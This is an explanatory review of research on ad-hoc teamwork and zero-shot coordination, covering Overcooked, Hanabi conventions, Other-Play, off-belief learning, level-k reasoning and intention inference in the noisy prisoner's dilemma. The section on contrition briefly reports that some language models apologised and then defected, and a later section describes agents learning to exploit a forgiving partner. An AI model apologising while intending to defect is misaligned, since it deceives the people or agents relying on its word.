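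*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 150 million recorded steps of Overcooked, played with 80 teammates that had learned the game by trial and error. In one method, Algorithm Distillation, a transformer learns to imitate an agent that is gradually improving with its teammate. In another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, it learns to predict the best next action from a record of earlier play. The transformers adapted much less when their new teammates were very different from those in the records.

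Jing and colleagues then paired the transformers with four kinds of teammates that followed hand-written rules. In familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 points and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer averaged 7.4, the same as an agent that acted at random. The transformers' scores stayed almost flat over 100 episodes with the same teammate. Giving them a longer history or a record of the teammate's actions did not reliably help.

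The teammate's competence had far more effect on the scores. With the most capable kind of teammate, a random agent's team scored between 35 and 40 points in four of the six familiar kitchens. With the least capable kind, no agent's team averaged more than one point in any of them. Algorithm Distillation averaged −18 in one kitchen, where the random agent averaged 0, because the game deducts points for wrong deliveries. An agent that judges cooperation by the team's score could therefore mistake its teammate's skill, or lack of skill, for its own.

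### Teammates with unknown or different goals

Most of these methods assume that the agent or its developer knows what reward the team is pursuing. *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption, so the agent has to infer its teammates' reward function from their behaviour and help them maximise it.

Before the agent meets its teammates, the researchers sample many possible reward functions and train stand-in teammates to pursue them. They train the agent alongside these stand-ins, with the reward function as an input to its policy. When the agent meets the real teammates, it compares their behaviour with recordings of the stand-ins:

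P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × Π_i Σ_j w_j(R) K(x_i, x_j)

Each x_i is a step by a real teammate, meaning what it did in a particular situation, and each x_j is a recorded step by a stand-in. K measures how similar the two steps are. The weight w_j(R) is larger when the stand-in's reward function is closer to R. A reward function therefore becomes more probable if stand-ins with similar rewards behaved like the real teammates. The agent can feed its estimate of the reward into its policy without further training.

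Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested the agent with 11 kinds of teammates on one StarCraft map. For each kind, they set the best agent's score to 100 and scaled the others accordingly. Their agent averaged 98.9. An agent that always played aggressively averaged 88.7. The best agent that was trained for many reward functions but could not infer the current one averaged 77.1.

This success is consistent with the proof that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's reward from its way of planning, because training with the stand-ins adds an assumption about competence. The agent interprets its teammates as if they pursued their rewards about as well as the stand-ins did. The tests also limited what a teammate could want. In StarCraft, every reward was some mixture of keeping the team healthy and damaging the enemy. With only these two goals to consider, an agent could mistake a teammate that is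 bad at attacking for one that prefers to stay safe.

The agent also adopts whatever reward it infers. This is appropriate when the agent should serve its teammates' goal, but an agent working for its own user would need to check that the inferred goal is compatible with the user's.

Nigam, Parikh and colleagues consider the opposite case in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* (2025, presented at AAMAS 2026). The agent knows the team's reward, but its teammates may not be pursuing it well. A teammate may have trained for another task or with other partners, or may be a human biased towards a different goal.

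Their algorithm, GPAT, starts with a library of policies, each trained with a different team. At every step, it takes the action with the highest value under any of these policies, without trying to find out which explanation is right. This lets the agent combine skills from several policies within one task, whereas a method that settles on the most likely type uses only one policy.

The values in the library may be wrong for a new team, because they depend on how the earlier teammates behaved. GPAT reduces this problem by using a difference reward, which estimates the agent's own contribution:

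Δr = r(agent's action, others' actions) − E[r(agent's usual action, others' actions)]

The second term is the average reward the team would get if the agent chose its action again from its usual policy and the others kept the same actions. If a teammate collects an object by itself, the team gets a point but the agent's difference reward is zero. Nigam and colleagues do not claim that this guarantees an improvement over the library's policies, because the values still come from earlier teams.

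In *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, Nigam (2026) reports that GPAT coordinated effectively when its library contained at least some relevant skills, but could struggle when it contained none. GPAT significantly outperformed the comparison methods in Overcooked, though all the methods fell further short of the best possible result there than in the other two environments, foraging and predator-prey.

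GPAT does not infer why a teammate behaves as it does, so it cannot mistake inability for a different aim, but it also cannot respond to the cause. For example, a robot trained for another task may need new instructions, while one with a weak gripper may need lighter objects. Nigam proposes adding inference about teammates in later work, so that the agent can adapt as it watches them.

### Predicting actions without knowing aims

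An agent can correctly predict every choice a teammate has made so far and still be wrong about what it wants. A teammate that always takes the top job may want to finish the jobs in order, or it may want easy jobs, which have so far always been at the top. Both explanations predict the same choices, so a statistical test on those choices cannot tell them apart.

If someone then moves the hardest jobs to the top, a teammate that wants easy jobs will start choosing from further down. An agent that has learned only that its teammate takes the top job will confidently make the wrong prediction, and may leave an urgent job at the top for a teammate that no longer intends to do it.

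The agent may not need to know the teammate's aim when conditions are stable. It can avoid duplicating the teammate's work just by predicting which job the teammate will take, without working out how much of the teammate's behavior reflects its aim and how much reflects its ability. The aim matters when the task, the rules or the teammate's incentives change, because the agent then has few relevant observations and has to work out what a teammate with that aim would do.

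Mirsky and colleagues describe one way for an agent to infer its teammate's current task. For each task the teammate might be doing, the agent measures how far the teammate's behaviour falls short of the best way to do it. Like inverse planning, this method can mislead an agent that overrates its teammate's competence.

Experiments have tested only some of the changes that could expose a wrong model. In a predator-prey game, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues changed their teammates' behaviour every 20 epochs (rounds of the experiment). Their agent, which had trained in advance on a wide range of rewards in that game, adapted within 5 to 10 epochs. When Jing and colleagues moved their agents to unfamiliar kitchens with unfamiliar teammates, Algorithm Distillation averaged 2.6 points and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer 6.9, both below the random agent's 8.0.

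A teammate may also stop wanting the task to succeed. A type-based agent can allow for this by including an obstructive type in its set of possible teammate types. If the set contains only helpful types, the agent will attribute deliberate obstruction to whichever of them would be most likely to act that way.

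## Coordinating with a partner trained separately

A teammate that shares the agent's goal and is very good at the task can still look obstructive, because the two may have learned incompatible ways of doing it. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that must avoid colliding. One pair trained together might learn to swerve right, and another pair to swerve left. Either rule works perfectly within its own pair, but when a robot from the first pair meets one from the second, they collide, and each has reason to infer that the other drove into its path.

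Swerving right to avoid an oncoming agent is a convention, because it works only if both agents do it. Agents pick up such conventions through self-play, a common way to train a team, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Once both copies swerve right, neither gains by trying left on its own, so the agent never learns to deal with partners that swerve left.

Researchers look for such conventions by comparing two scores. The self-play score is what an agent achieves with the partners it trained with. The cross-play score is what it achieves with partners from separate training runs, usually of the same algorithm. Since all these agents pursue the same reward and do well with their own partners, a far lower cross-play score probably means that their conventions clash.

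### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered from 1 to 5. The team tries to build one stack of each colour in order and scores a point for every card it adds, up to 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. Under the usual scoring, a team that loses all three gets zero.

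Hints are scarce, so players try to infer more from each one than its literal meaning. Suppose a player points out its partner's only green card. The literal meaning is that this card is green and the others are not. But the player could have given a different hint, and may have chosen this one because the green card is safe to play. If both players name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this card".

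Agents that learn through self-play develop much stranger codes. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. In one badly matched pair, an agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner thought it was being told to play its second.

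Each agent's sensible move looks like a blunder to the other. The first agent sees its partner risk a life on a card the first agent never recommended. The second plays a card because of a hint and finds that the card is useless. An agent working with a stranger should therefore consider that one of them may have misread a signal, as well as that the stranger may be unable or unwilling to help. A set of teammate types could cover misread signals, but it would need a type for every code a partner might have learned.

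People rely on conventions too, but they can teach them to one another. Competitive Hanabi players publish theirs, as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) notes. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how far players go beyond the literal hints:

convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

The predicted failure rate assumes a player who uses only the literal hints and the visible cards. If a card could be any of eight unseen cards, and three of those would fit, the predicted chance of failure is 5/8. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap between predicted and actual failure rates approaches zero over many games if the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. In 425 games from an online community that teaches conventions, people failed 26.2 percentage points less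 often than predicted. For cards that no hint had pointed to, the difference was 46 points.

The same study includes games between people and three older AI players. Two of these, Full and Intentional, chose each hint for the action they wanted the person to take. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without reasoning in this way. The cards people played had similar predicted failure rates with all three partners, between 38% and 41%. But the plays failed 34.4% of the time with Outer, and only 14.4% with the partner that suited people best. People probably read instructions into Outer's hints that were not there, although the convention gap cannot show exactly what a player inferred.

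### Other-Play and the lever game

Other-Play, a method Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains agents to avoid conventions that a stranger could not guess. They explain it with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they choose the same lever.

An agent that trains through self-play will settle on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, and it will always score 1 with its training partner. With a partner from another training run, which may have settled on any of the nine, it can expect only 1/9, or about 0.11. The lever that gives 0.9 is the only one both players can single out without agreeing in advance, so two agents trained separately do best by choosing it.

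Other-Play finds this answer by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the expected score when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂, and Φ for the set of all symmetries. Self-play looks for the policies that maximise J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

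E over φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. If both policies choose lever 3, the relabelling may turn the partner's choice into any of the nine equal levers, so the expected score is 0.11. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays the same, so choosing it scores 0.9.

This works only if both agents prepare for partners they haven't trained with. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to do well with a group of self-play partners would choose at random among the nine levers, because those are the levers its partners use. In ad hoc teamwork, by contrast, the agent takes its teammates as they are.

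In Hanabi, the symmetries are the ways of swapping colours. Under Other-Play, each agent sees the colours in its own random arrangement during training, so a pair cannot learn that blue means "play your first card". When Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, the cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32. SAD agents that also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable scored 17.65, and adding Other-Play raised this to 22.07.

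Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second, counting points scored before they ran out of lives. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. This small test suggested that avoiding private codes helps agents cooperate with people as well as with other agents.

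Other-Play's main weakness is that the developer must know the symmetries and supply them to the algorithm. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi, but much harder for agents that share an office's files or a warehouse floor. Other-Play also allows conventions that do not depend on telling symmetrical options apart. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are arranged.

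### When symmetries leave more than one answer

Treutlein and colleagues formalised the problem of choosing an algorithm when developers cannot agree on labels, and showed that Other-Play can lead to several incompatible policies. Hu and colleagues had argued that Other-Play was the best choice in this situation, but their proof assumed that it would always lead to a single best policy.

One example is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players score 1 if they choose the same lever and −1 if they do not. After the first round, each sees what the other chose. Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so both players choose at random. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they do not match, they choose at random again.

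Repeating and switching are equally good under Other-Play's objective, with an expected total of 0.5 points. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after succeeding in the first, and their expected total is −0.5. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on this game, different runs learned different rules. The researchers suggest that the same problem may explain part of the gap between Other-Play's self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi.

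Other-Play can find several policies that score equally well but fail when paired with each other. "A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination" (Treutlein et al., 2021) adds a tie-breaking function, which gives each policy a number so that all developers can choose the one with the highest. The paper proves that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal when developers can agree on an algorithm but not on labels for actions and observations. In the experiments, the function was a neural network with random weights, and all the agents had to use the same one.

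Treutlein and colleagues find this solution unsatisfactory because a shared random network is itself an arbitrary convention. Developers who could agree on one could instead agree directly on which side to swerve. They conclude that the problem should allow developers to share only general ideas about how to train an agent, not code, parameters or random seeds. "Repeat what worked" might count as such an idea. They acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague and do not offer a formal definition.

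### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) blocks private codes without using symmetries. A hint can carry a private meaning only if the receiver draws conclusions from the sender's decision to give it. Off-belief learning trains the receiver to treat that decision as random.

The method starts with a fixed baseline policy, π₀, which usually chooses at random among the legal actions. The agent learns a new policy, π₁, as follows:

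1. It considers everything it has observed and works out how likely each possible state of the game would be if π₀ had chosen all the past actions. In Hanabi, this means estimating which cards it holds.
2. It estimates how well each available action would turn out from those states if all players followed π₁ from then on.
3. It favours the actions with the highest estimates.

In symbols, the value of action a after the agent has observed history τ is

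Q(a | τ) = E[total reward from a, then π₁ | τ, past actions from π₀]

and the agent chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/T). This is the exp(βQ) rule from inverse planning with β = 1/T, so a low T leaves little randomness.

An agent that interprets a green hint as if it came from a random player learns only that the card is green. Even a random player can give only true hints, but it doesn't choose them for a reason. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on their literal content. Hu and colleagues call the result a grounded policy.

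The past actions in a real game come from π₁, so the agent cannot simply learn from the game's outcome. During training, the algorithm draws an imaginary hand that fits the hints as if π₀ had given them, simulates the next few moves with that hand, and uses the result to update the policy.

A small game shows how off-belief learning differs from self-play. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but the light has no agreed meaning. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Self-play agents learned to use the light, but in some runs "on" meant cat and in others it meant dog, so pairs from different runs scored either 10 or −10. With off-belief learning, Alice removed the barrier and the pair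 scored 5, even when the agents came from separate runs.

Off-belief learning can produce only one policy for any given π₀ and T, so developers who start from the same baseline will, in principle, end up with compatible agents without consulting each other. They do have to agree on the baseline, but "assume that past actions were random" is closer than a shared neural network to the kind of general idea that Treutlein and colleagues would allow.

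Ignoring the reasons behind a partner's actions also loses useful information. Off-belief learning restores some of it by repeating the process, with the level 1 policy as the new baseline. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had chosen them. Level 1 agents tend to share useful facts, so when its partner mentions a card, a level 2 agent can infer that the card is probably important. If its partner avoids a move that looks good, it can infer that the partner knows of a reason against it. Each higher level builds on the one below in the same way, adding one step of inference about the partner's reasons, and separately trained agents add these steps in the same order.

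### Level-k reasoning

Level-k reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory, also builds a series of policies from a random one. A level 1 agent learns the best response to a partner that acts at random, a level 2 agent learns the best response to level 1, and so on. Unlike off-belief learning, it assumes that the partner's future actions, as well as its past ones, come from the level below. A level 1 agent has no reason to give a hint because it expects its partner to ignore it. In the game with the pet, level 1 agents ended the game for 1 point.

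Early attempts to use level-k reasoning in Hanabi did poorly. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) improved the results by training all levels at the same time instead of one after another. Trained in sequence, each agent adapted too closely to the one fixed partner below it. A level 5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level 4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in about 20% of games with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.4% with its own.

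When all levels train together, each agent's partner from the level below keeps changing, so the agent has to learn to work with many versions of it. With this training, the two averages were 23.47 and 23.16, and the agents lost all their lives in fewer than 1% of games with either kind of partner. Cui and colleagues improved the results further by training another agent to respond to the whole series of levels.

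The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The human proxy is a program trained to imitate people's moves in games from an online platform. The level-k results come from Cui and colleagues, and the rest come from the off-belief learning experiments.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play training) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
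| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| Level-k, trained in sequence | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Level-k, trained together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Level-k, response to all levels | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

At level 1 of off-belief learning, two agents can score nearly 21 points using only the literal content of hints. Inferring the partner's reasons adds about three points in cross-play. The best version of level-k comes close to off-belief learning, and Cui and colleagues put it slightly ahead with the human proxy because they report off-belief learning's score as 16.00 instead of 16.76. Level-k also requires less from the developer, since the agents only need to play the game, while off-belief learning needs a simulator that can continue a game from an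 imagined state.

Off-belief learning also depends on players taking turns. If two robots must swerve at the same moment, neither has a past action to interpret, and the method becomes the same as self-play. Developers can avoid this by treating one robot as if it moved first, but they must agree on which one.

### What a high cross-play score can hide

Every method in the table scores lower with the human proxy than in cross-play. The difference is more than six points for all of them except SAD and the sequential version of level-k, whose cross-play scores were already low. One reason is that cross-play usually pairs agents trained with the same algorithm, and these may all have learned the same convention. In Hanabi, Other-Play agents almost always use a number hint to tell a partner to play a card. They averaged 21.77 points with one another but only 4.05 with an agent that used colour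 hints instead.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, tested 30 agents from three algorithms in all 900 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how often the new partner would have chosen the same action as the agent's training partner. Pairings with more matching choices tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.874 and 0.905 for the three algorithms. A good cross-play score may therefore mean only that the new partner resembles the old one.

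Yu and colleagues tried to make agents less dependent on this resemblance by replacing 20% of the partner's actions with random ones late in training. This raised SAD's average score with agents trained by other algorithms from 11.32 to 13.19. Other-Play lowered the score to 9.25 in the same tests, so its benefits may depend on how developers train the underlying agents.

### Newer tests with people and language models

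The human proxy in the table dates from 2021. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stronger proxies from more than 100,000 two-player games by people who used published conventions. The proxies first learned to imitate these players, then improved through self-play with a penalty for moving too far from human play. They averaged 22.76 points when playing with one another.

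Level 4 of off-belief learning averaged 21.04 with the new proxies, less than two points below the proxies' own score, even though it trained without human games. Other-Play averaged 13.91. An agent trained with a model that imitates people, built from the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, averaged 19.41. The larger gaps in the earlier table therefore partly reflect the weakness of the older proxy. The new proxies are still programs, and Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet checked them against people in live games.

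DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, averaged only 5.43 points with the two-player proxies. When the researchers described the human conventions in its instructions, its average rose to 9.91, but at least half of its games still scored zero. With three players it averaged more than 14 points, the highest of any method tested in that setting, though off-belief learning was not tested there. Knowing a partner's conventions evidently helps, but an agent must also apply them reliably.

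Earlier tests with people show that experts depend heavily on partners they know. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), agents trained with human data did better than human experts when paired with a wide range of unfamiliar players. The experts, who had all played for more than 500 hours, had a clear lead when playing with other experts. Many advanced players mostly play with people they know and refine their strategies together after each game.

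Another way to avoid narrow conventions is to vary the task. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents through self-play in a huge variety of randomly generated Overcooked kitchens. A habit such as "always walk clockwise" is of little use when the walls and ovens are in different places in each kitchen, so the agents had to learn more general ways to cooperate. Comparison agents trained in a single kitchen scored nothing when tested in 100 new kitchens.

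Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play in two kitchens that their agents had never seen. The agents scored better with people than one established method, Fictitious Co-Play, but worse than another, E3T. Both of those methods had trained in the two kitchens. People nevertheless preferred the new agents, which bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents lost points by adapting to people who were using poor strategies. A team's score can therefore understate how well an agent responds to what its partner is trying to do.

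Several methods from 2026 give agents more information about their partners or a wider range of situations to learn from:

- Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, train an agent to infer where its partner is and how it tends to behave while it is out of sight. Their method had the highest average score on all three of their benchmarks.
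- Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, encourage agents to attend to the same prominent objects, which gives strangers something in common that they did not have to agree on.
- Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, block some states during training to create virtual environments, so that the agent meets a wider range of imperfect partners. They report strong results with people.

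It is still unclear how well cross-play predicts which agents will work best with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned study that will compare agents' rankings in cross-play with their rankings when paired with people.

Language models may be less prone to private codes than agents that learn a game from scratch. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in Hanabi. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points when given a summary of what each player could deduce. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

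In a harder version, where the models had to keep track of the deductions themselves, all-Grok 3 Mini teams averaged 14.9 points and all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3. When one Grok 3 Mini joined a team of o4-minis, the team scored between the two, without the collapse seen in SAD. The models may already share conventions because they learned from similar human writing. But Ramesh and colleagues tested only this one combination, and a mixed team can reach a middling score without its members understanding one another well.

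Even with identical instructions, the models developed different styles. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until the team had lost two lives and then became cautious, whereas Grok 3 Mini consistently avoided losing lives. A cautious partner could easily mistake Gemini's style for carelessness, although both models had the same goal of a high score.

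## When an accidental defection is read as a hostile one

In Hanabi, no player gains by harming the team, so a partner's bad move is probably a mistake or a misread signal. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does gain by defecting, so an agent that sees its partner defect has to consider that the partner meant to do it, though it may still be an accident. For example, an agent's connection may drop while it is trying to send a file, and its partner sees only that no file came.

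Researchers study accidental defections by adding execution noise to the game. Whenever a player chooses a move, the opposite move takes effect with a small probability, ε. The other player sees the move that took effect but not the one its partner chose.

### How one slip spreads

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat. In round 2, A chooses to cooperate, but a slip turns its move into a defection.

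| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | cooperates | defects (slip) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| **B** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, each retaliating for the other's last defection, and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

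Only another slip can break the pattern. With 5% noise, the next slip comes after about ten rounds on average, and it is as likely to leave both players defecting every round as to restore cooperation. Over a long enough game, the players spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they chose by tossing coins. Rarer slips only delay this result. As Mahadew and Shock (2026) note in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Per Molander showed in 1985 that even a tiny error rate ruins tit-for-tat.

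### Generosity, contrition and waiting for evidence

The oldest remedy is generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes answers a defection with cooperation. If it does so 10% of the time, a run of retaliation lasts about ten rounds, and if it does so a third of the time, about three. But a partner that always defects can exploit the agent in the same share of rounds, so the strategy makes sense only if such partners are uncommon.

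Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it ignores a single slip. Au and Nau (2006) report in *Accident or Intention* that it lost in Axelrod's second tournament to Tester, a program that could defect every other move.

Contrition relies on the player that slipped to restore cooperation. In the example, a contrite A would accept B's defection in round 3 as deserved and cooperate in round 4. B would cooperate too, because it copies A's move from round 3, and the retaliation would end. This assumes that A knows it slipped, but in the version of the game that Au and Nau studied, a player cannot tell whether noise has changed its own move. Contrition also requires a partner that stops after retaliating once. According to *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, generous tit-for-tat is highly effective against players that have not adapted to noise,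 but contrite tit-for-tat restores cooperation even faster among players that have. Verbal apologies are less dependable. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) found in *From Apology to Action* that some language models apologised and then defected.

Au and Nau's own program, the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), is designed to distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones. It learns how its partner responds to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. When the partner responds to an outcome the same way several times in a row, DBS treats that response as a fixed rule. If the partner then breaks the rule, DBS carries on for a while as if nothing had changed. If the partner returns to the rule, the violation was probably an accident. If the violations continue past a limit (four in the most successful version), DBS treats them as a real change in the partner's behaviour.

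DBS waits this long because accidents often come close together. With 10% noise, there is an 84% chance that a given player will slip twice in a row at some point in a 200-round game.

In a 2005 competition with 10% noise, the best version of DBS came third out of 165 programs. The two programs ahead of it each had 19 helpers designed to give them points. Tit-for-two-tats came 30th and tit-for-tat 33rd. DBS was about as forgiving as tit-for-two-tats but harder to exploit. Against programs outside the teams with helpers, DBS achieved mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds and tit-for-two-tats in 55%, but DBS cooperated with a defecting partner in only 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for tit-for-two-tats. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes a later tournament with 5% noise in which DBS had the best median payoff, beating strategies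 trained for noisy play.

The test works only if the partner follows regular rules, since a partner that often chooses at random has none to break. Au and Nau also describe a "hypocrite" that plays tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defects without provocation. DBS cannot distinguish these defections from accidents, so a partner that knows roughly how often accidents happen can pass off some deliberate defections as accidents.

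### Inferring which move the partner chose

Mahadew and Shock replace the fixed limit with a probability. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the move a partner chooses is a hidden state and the move that takes effect is a noisy observation of it. Their agent learns how likely its partner is to choose to cooperate in each situation, and uses this to judge whether a defection was deliberate.

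Mahadew and Shock call the hidden move the partner's intention, but their model does not distinguish a defection meant to exploit the agent from one meant to punish it.

Let p be the probability, before the partner moves, that it will choose to cooperate. For a defection to be an accident, the partner must choose to cooperate and then slip, which has probability εp. For it to be deliberate, the partner must choose to defect and not slip, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − p). By Bayes' rule,

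P(chose to cooperate | defection) = εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)]

An accident is the likelier explanation if εp is greater than (1 − ε)(1 − p). Multiplying out the second expression gives 1 − p − ε + εp. The εp terms cancel, which leaves

p > 1 − ε

A defection is more likely to be an accident than deliberate only if deliberate defections are rarer than slips. Suppose noise reverses 10% of choices and the agent is 95% sure that its partner will choose to cooperate. The probability of an accidental defection is then 0.095 and that of a deliberate one is 0.045, so if the partner defects, there is a 68% chance that it was an accident. If the agent had been only 85% sure, the chance would be 39%. An agent that is fairly confident in its partner may therefore still be right to conclude that a particular defection was deliberate.

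Under the rule, the agent needs more prior trust to read a defection as an accident when accidents are rarer. With 1% noise, it must have been more than 99% sure of cooperation before the defection to consider an accident more likely than hostility.

Even when a defection was probably deliberate, an agent may do better to forgive it if retaliating would start a long and damaging feud. Mahadew and Shock's agent therefore plans several rounds ahead, and it values moves that help it learn how its partner responds, as well as moves that earn high rewards.

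### Evidence from several rounds

An agent can also judge a run of moves together. Suppose it sees k defections in h rounds. Mahadew and Shock compare two explanations: the partner chose to cooperate in every round, or it chose to defect in every round. They give the first a prior probability of pʰ, because the partner must choose cooperation h times, and the second all the remaining probability, 1 − pʰ. The agent attributes the defections to noise if

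pʰ × εᵏ(1 − ε)ʰ⁻ᵏ > (1 − pʰ) × (1 − ε)ᵏεʰ⁻ᵏ

Taking logarithms and solving for k gives

k < ½ [h + ln(pʰ / (1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε) / ε)]

To limit how many defections it attributes to noise, the agent starts from half the rounds and adjusts that number according to how much it trusts its partner. The adjustment is smaller when noise is low, because each move is then stronger evidence of what the partner chose. With h = 5, ε = 0.10 and p = 0.907, the limit is 2.6, so the agent can attribute two defections in five rounds to noise. With h = 1 and k = 1, the formula reduces to the one-step rule.

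Comparing only these two explanations makes the agent too forgiving, because a partner may defect deliberately just once. Mahadew and Shock consider such mixed cases in an appendix and conclude that they make no difference at noise levels where cooperation survives. However, their figures are inconsistent, because the main analysis allows two defections in five rounds while the appendix starts from one under the same conditions. With 5% noise and the value of p that their agents learned, the two-explanation formula allows two defections, but including the mixed cases reduces this to one.

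### When both agents infer

The experiments used the standard payoffs and six noise levels from 0 to 25%. For each condition, Mahadew and Shock ran 5,000 rounds with each of 30 random seeds. Their agent played against tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and a separate copy of itself. They compared it with an agent that learned and planned in a similar way but treated the executed moves as the true state of the game. This action-only agent could not represent a partner that chose to cooperate but defected by accident.

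Against tit-for-tat, the agent that inferred its partner's choices cooperated more successfully than the action-only agent at most noise levels, but their results converged at 25% noise. The advantage was probably small. In shorter trial runs with the same settings, the inferring agent achieved mutual cooperation in 38% of rounds at 15% noise, compared with 27% for the action-only agent. But at 10% noise, it did so in 63% of rounds, compared with 67%.

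The agent's interest in learning about its partner mattered more. In the main experiment, the agent reached about 70% mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat at 10% noise. When Mahadew and Shock removed this interest, neither kind of agent exceeded 20% against tit-for-tat. An agent has to try cooperating to discover that tit-for-tat will cooperate in return.

Against win-stay-lose-shift, both kinds of agents stopped cooperating as soon as there was any noise, yet they still scored well. They had learned that this partner resumes cooperating after a round of mutual defection. An agent that always defects therefore alternates between 5 points and 1 point, averaging 3, while its partner averages 0.5. The agent that inferred its partner's choices was slower to start exploiting it and scored slightly less. Modeling a partner better does not make an agent more cooperative if the agent learns that exploiting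 the partner earns more points.

When two of the inferring agents played each other, they cooperated well at low noise, but mutual cooperation fell from about 60% of rounds to about 25% as noise rose from 10% to 15%. The action-only agents' cooperation declined gradually, and at high noise they cooperated more than the inferring agents did.

Mahadew and Shock explain the collapse with the figures below. Here, p is the learned probability, measured after 500 rounds, that a partner will choose to cooperate after both players have done so. These agents planned five rounds ahead, so p⁵ is the probability that the partner will choose to cooperate in all five.

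| Noise | p | p⁵ | Defections in five rounds that the formula attributes to noise | Actual mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 0.790 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.614 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.255 | 2 | 0.25 |

The agents could still distinguish a consistently cooperative partner from a consistently hostile one. At 15% noise, a partner that always chooses to cooperate will produce at most two defections in five rounds 97.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for one that always chooses to defect. But the partner's behaviour changed. By 15% noise, an agent could expect about a three-in-four chance that its partner would choose to defect at least once in the next five rounds, and p⁵ had fallen below one half.

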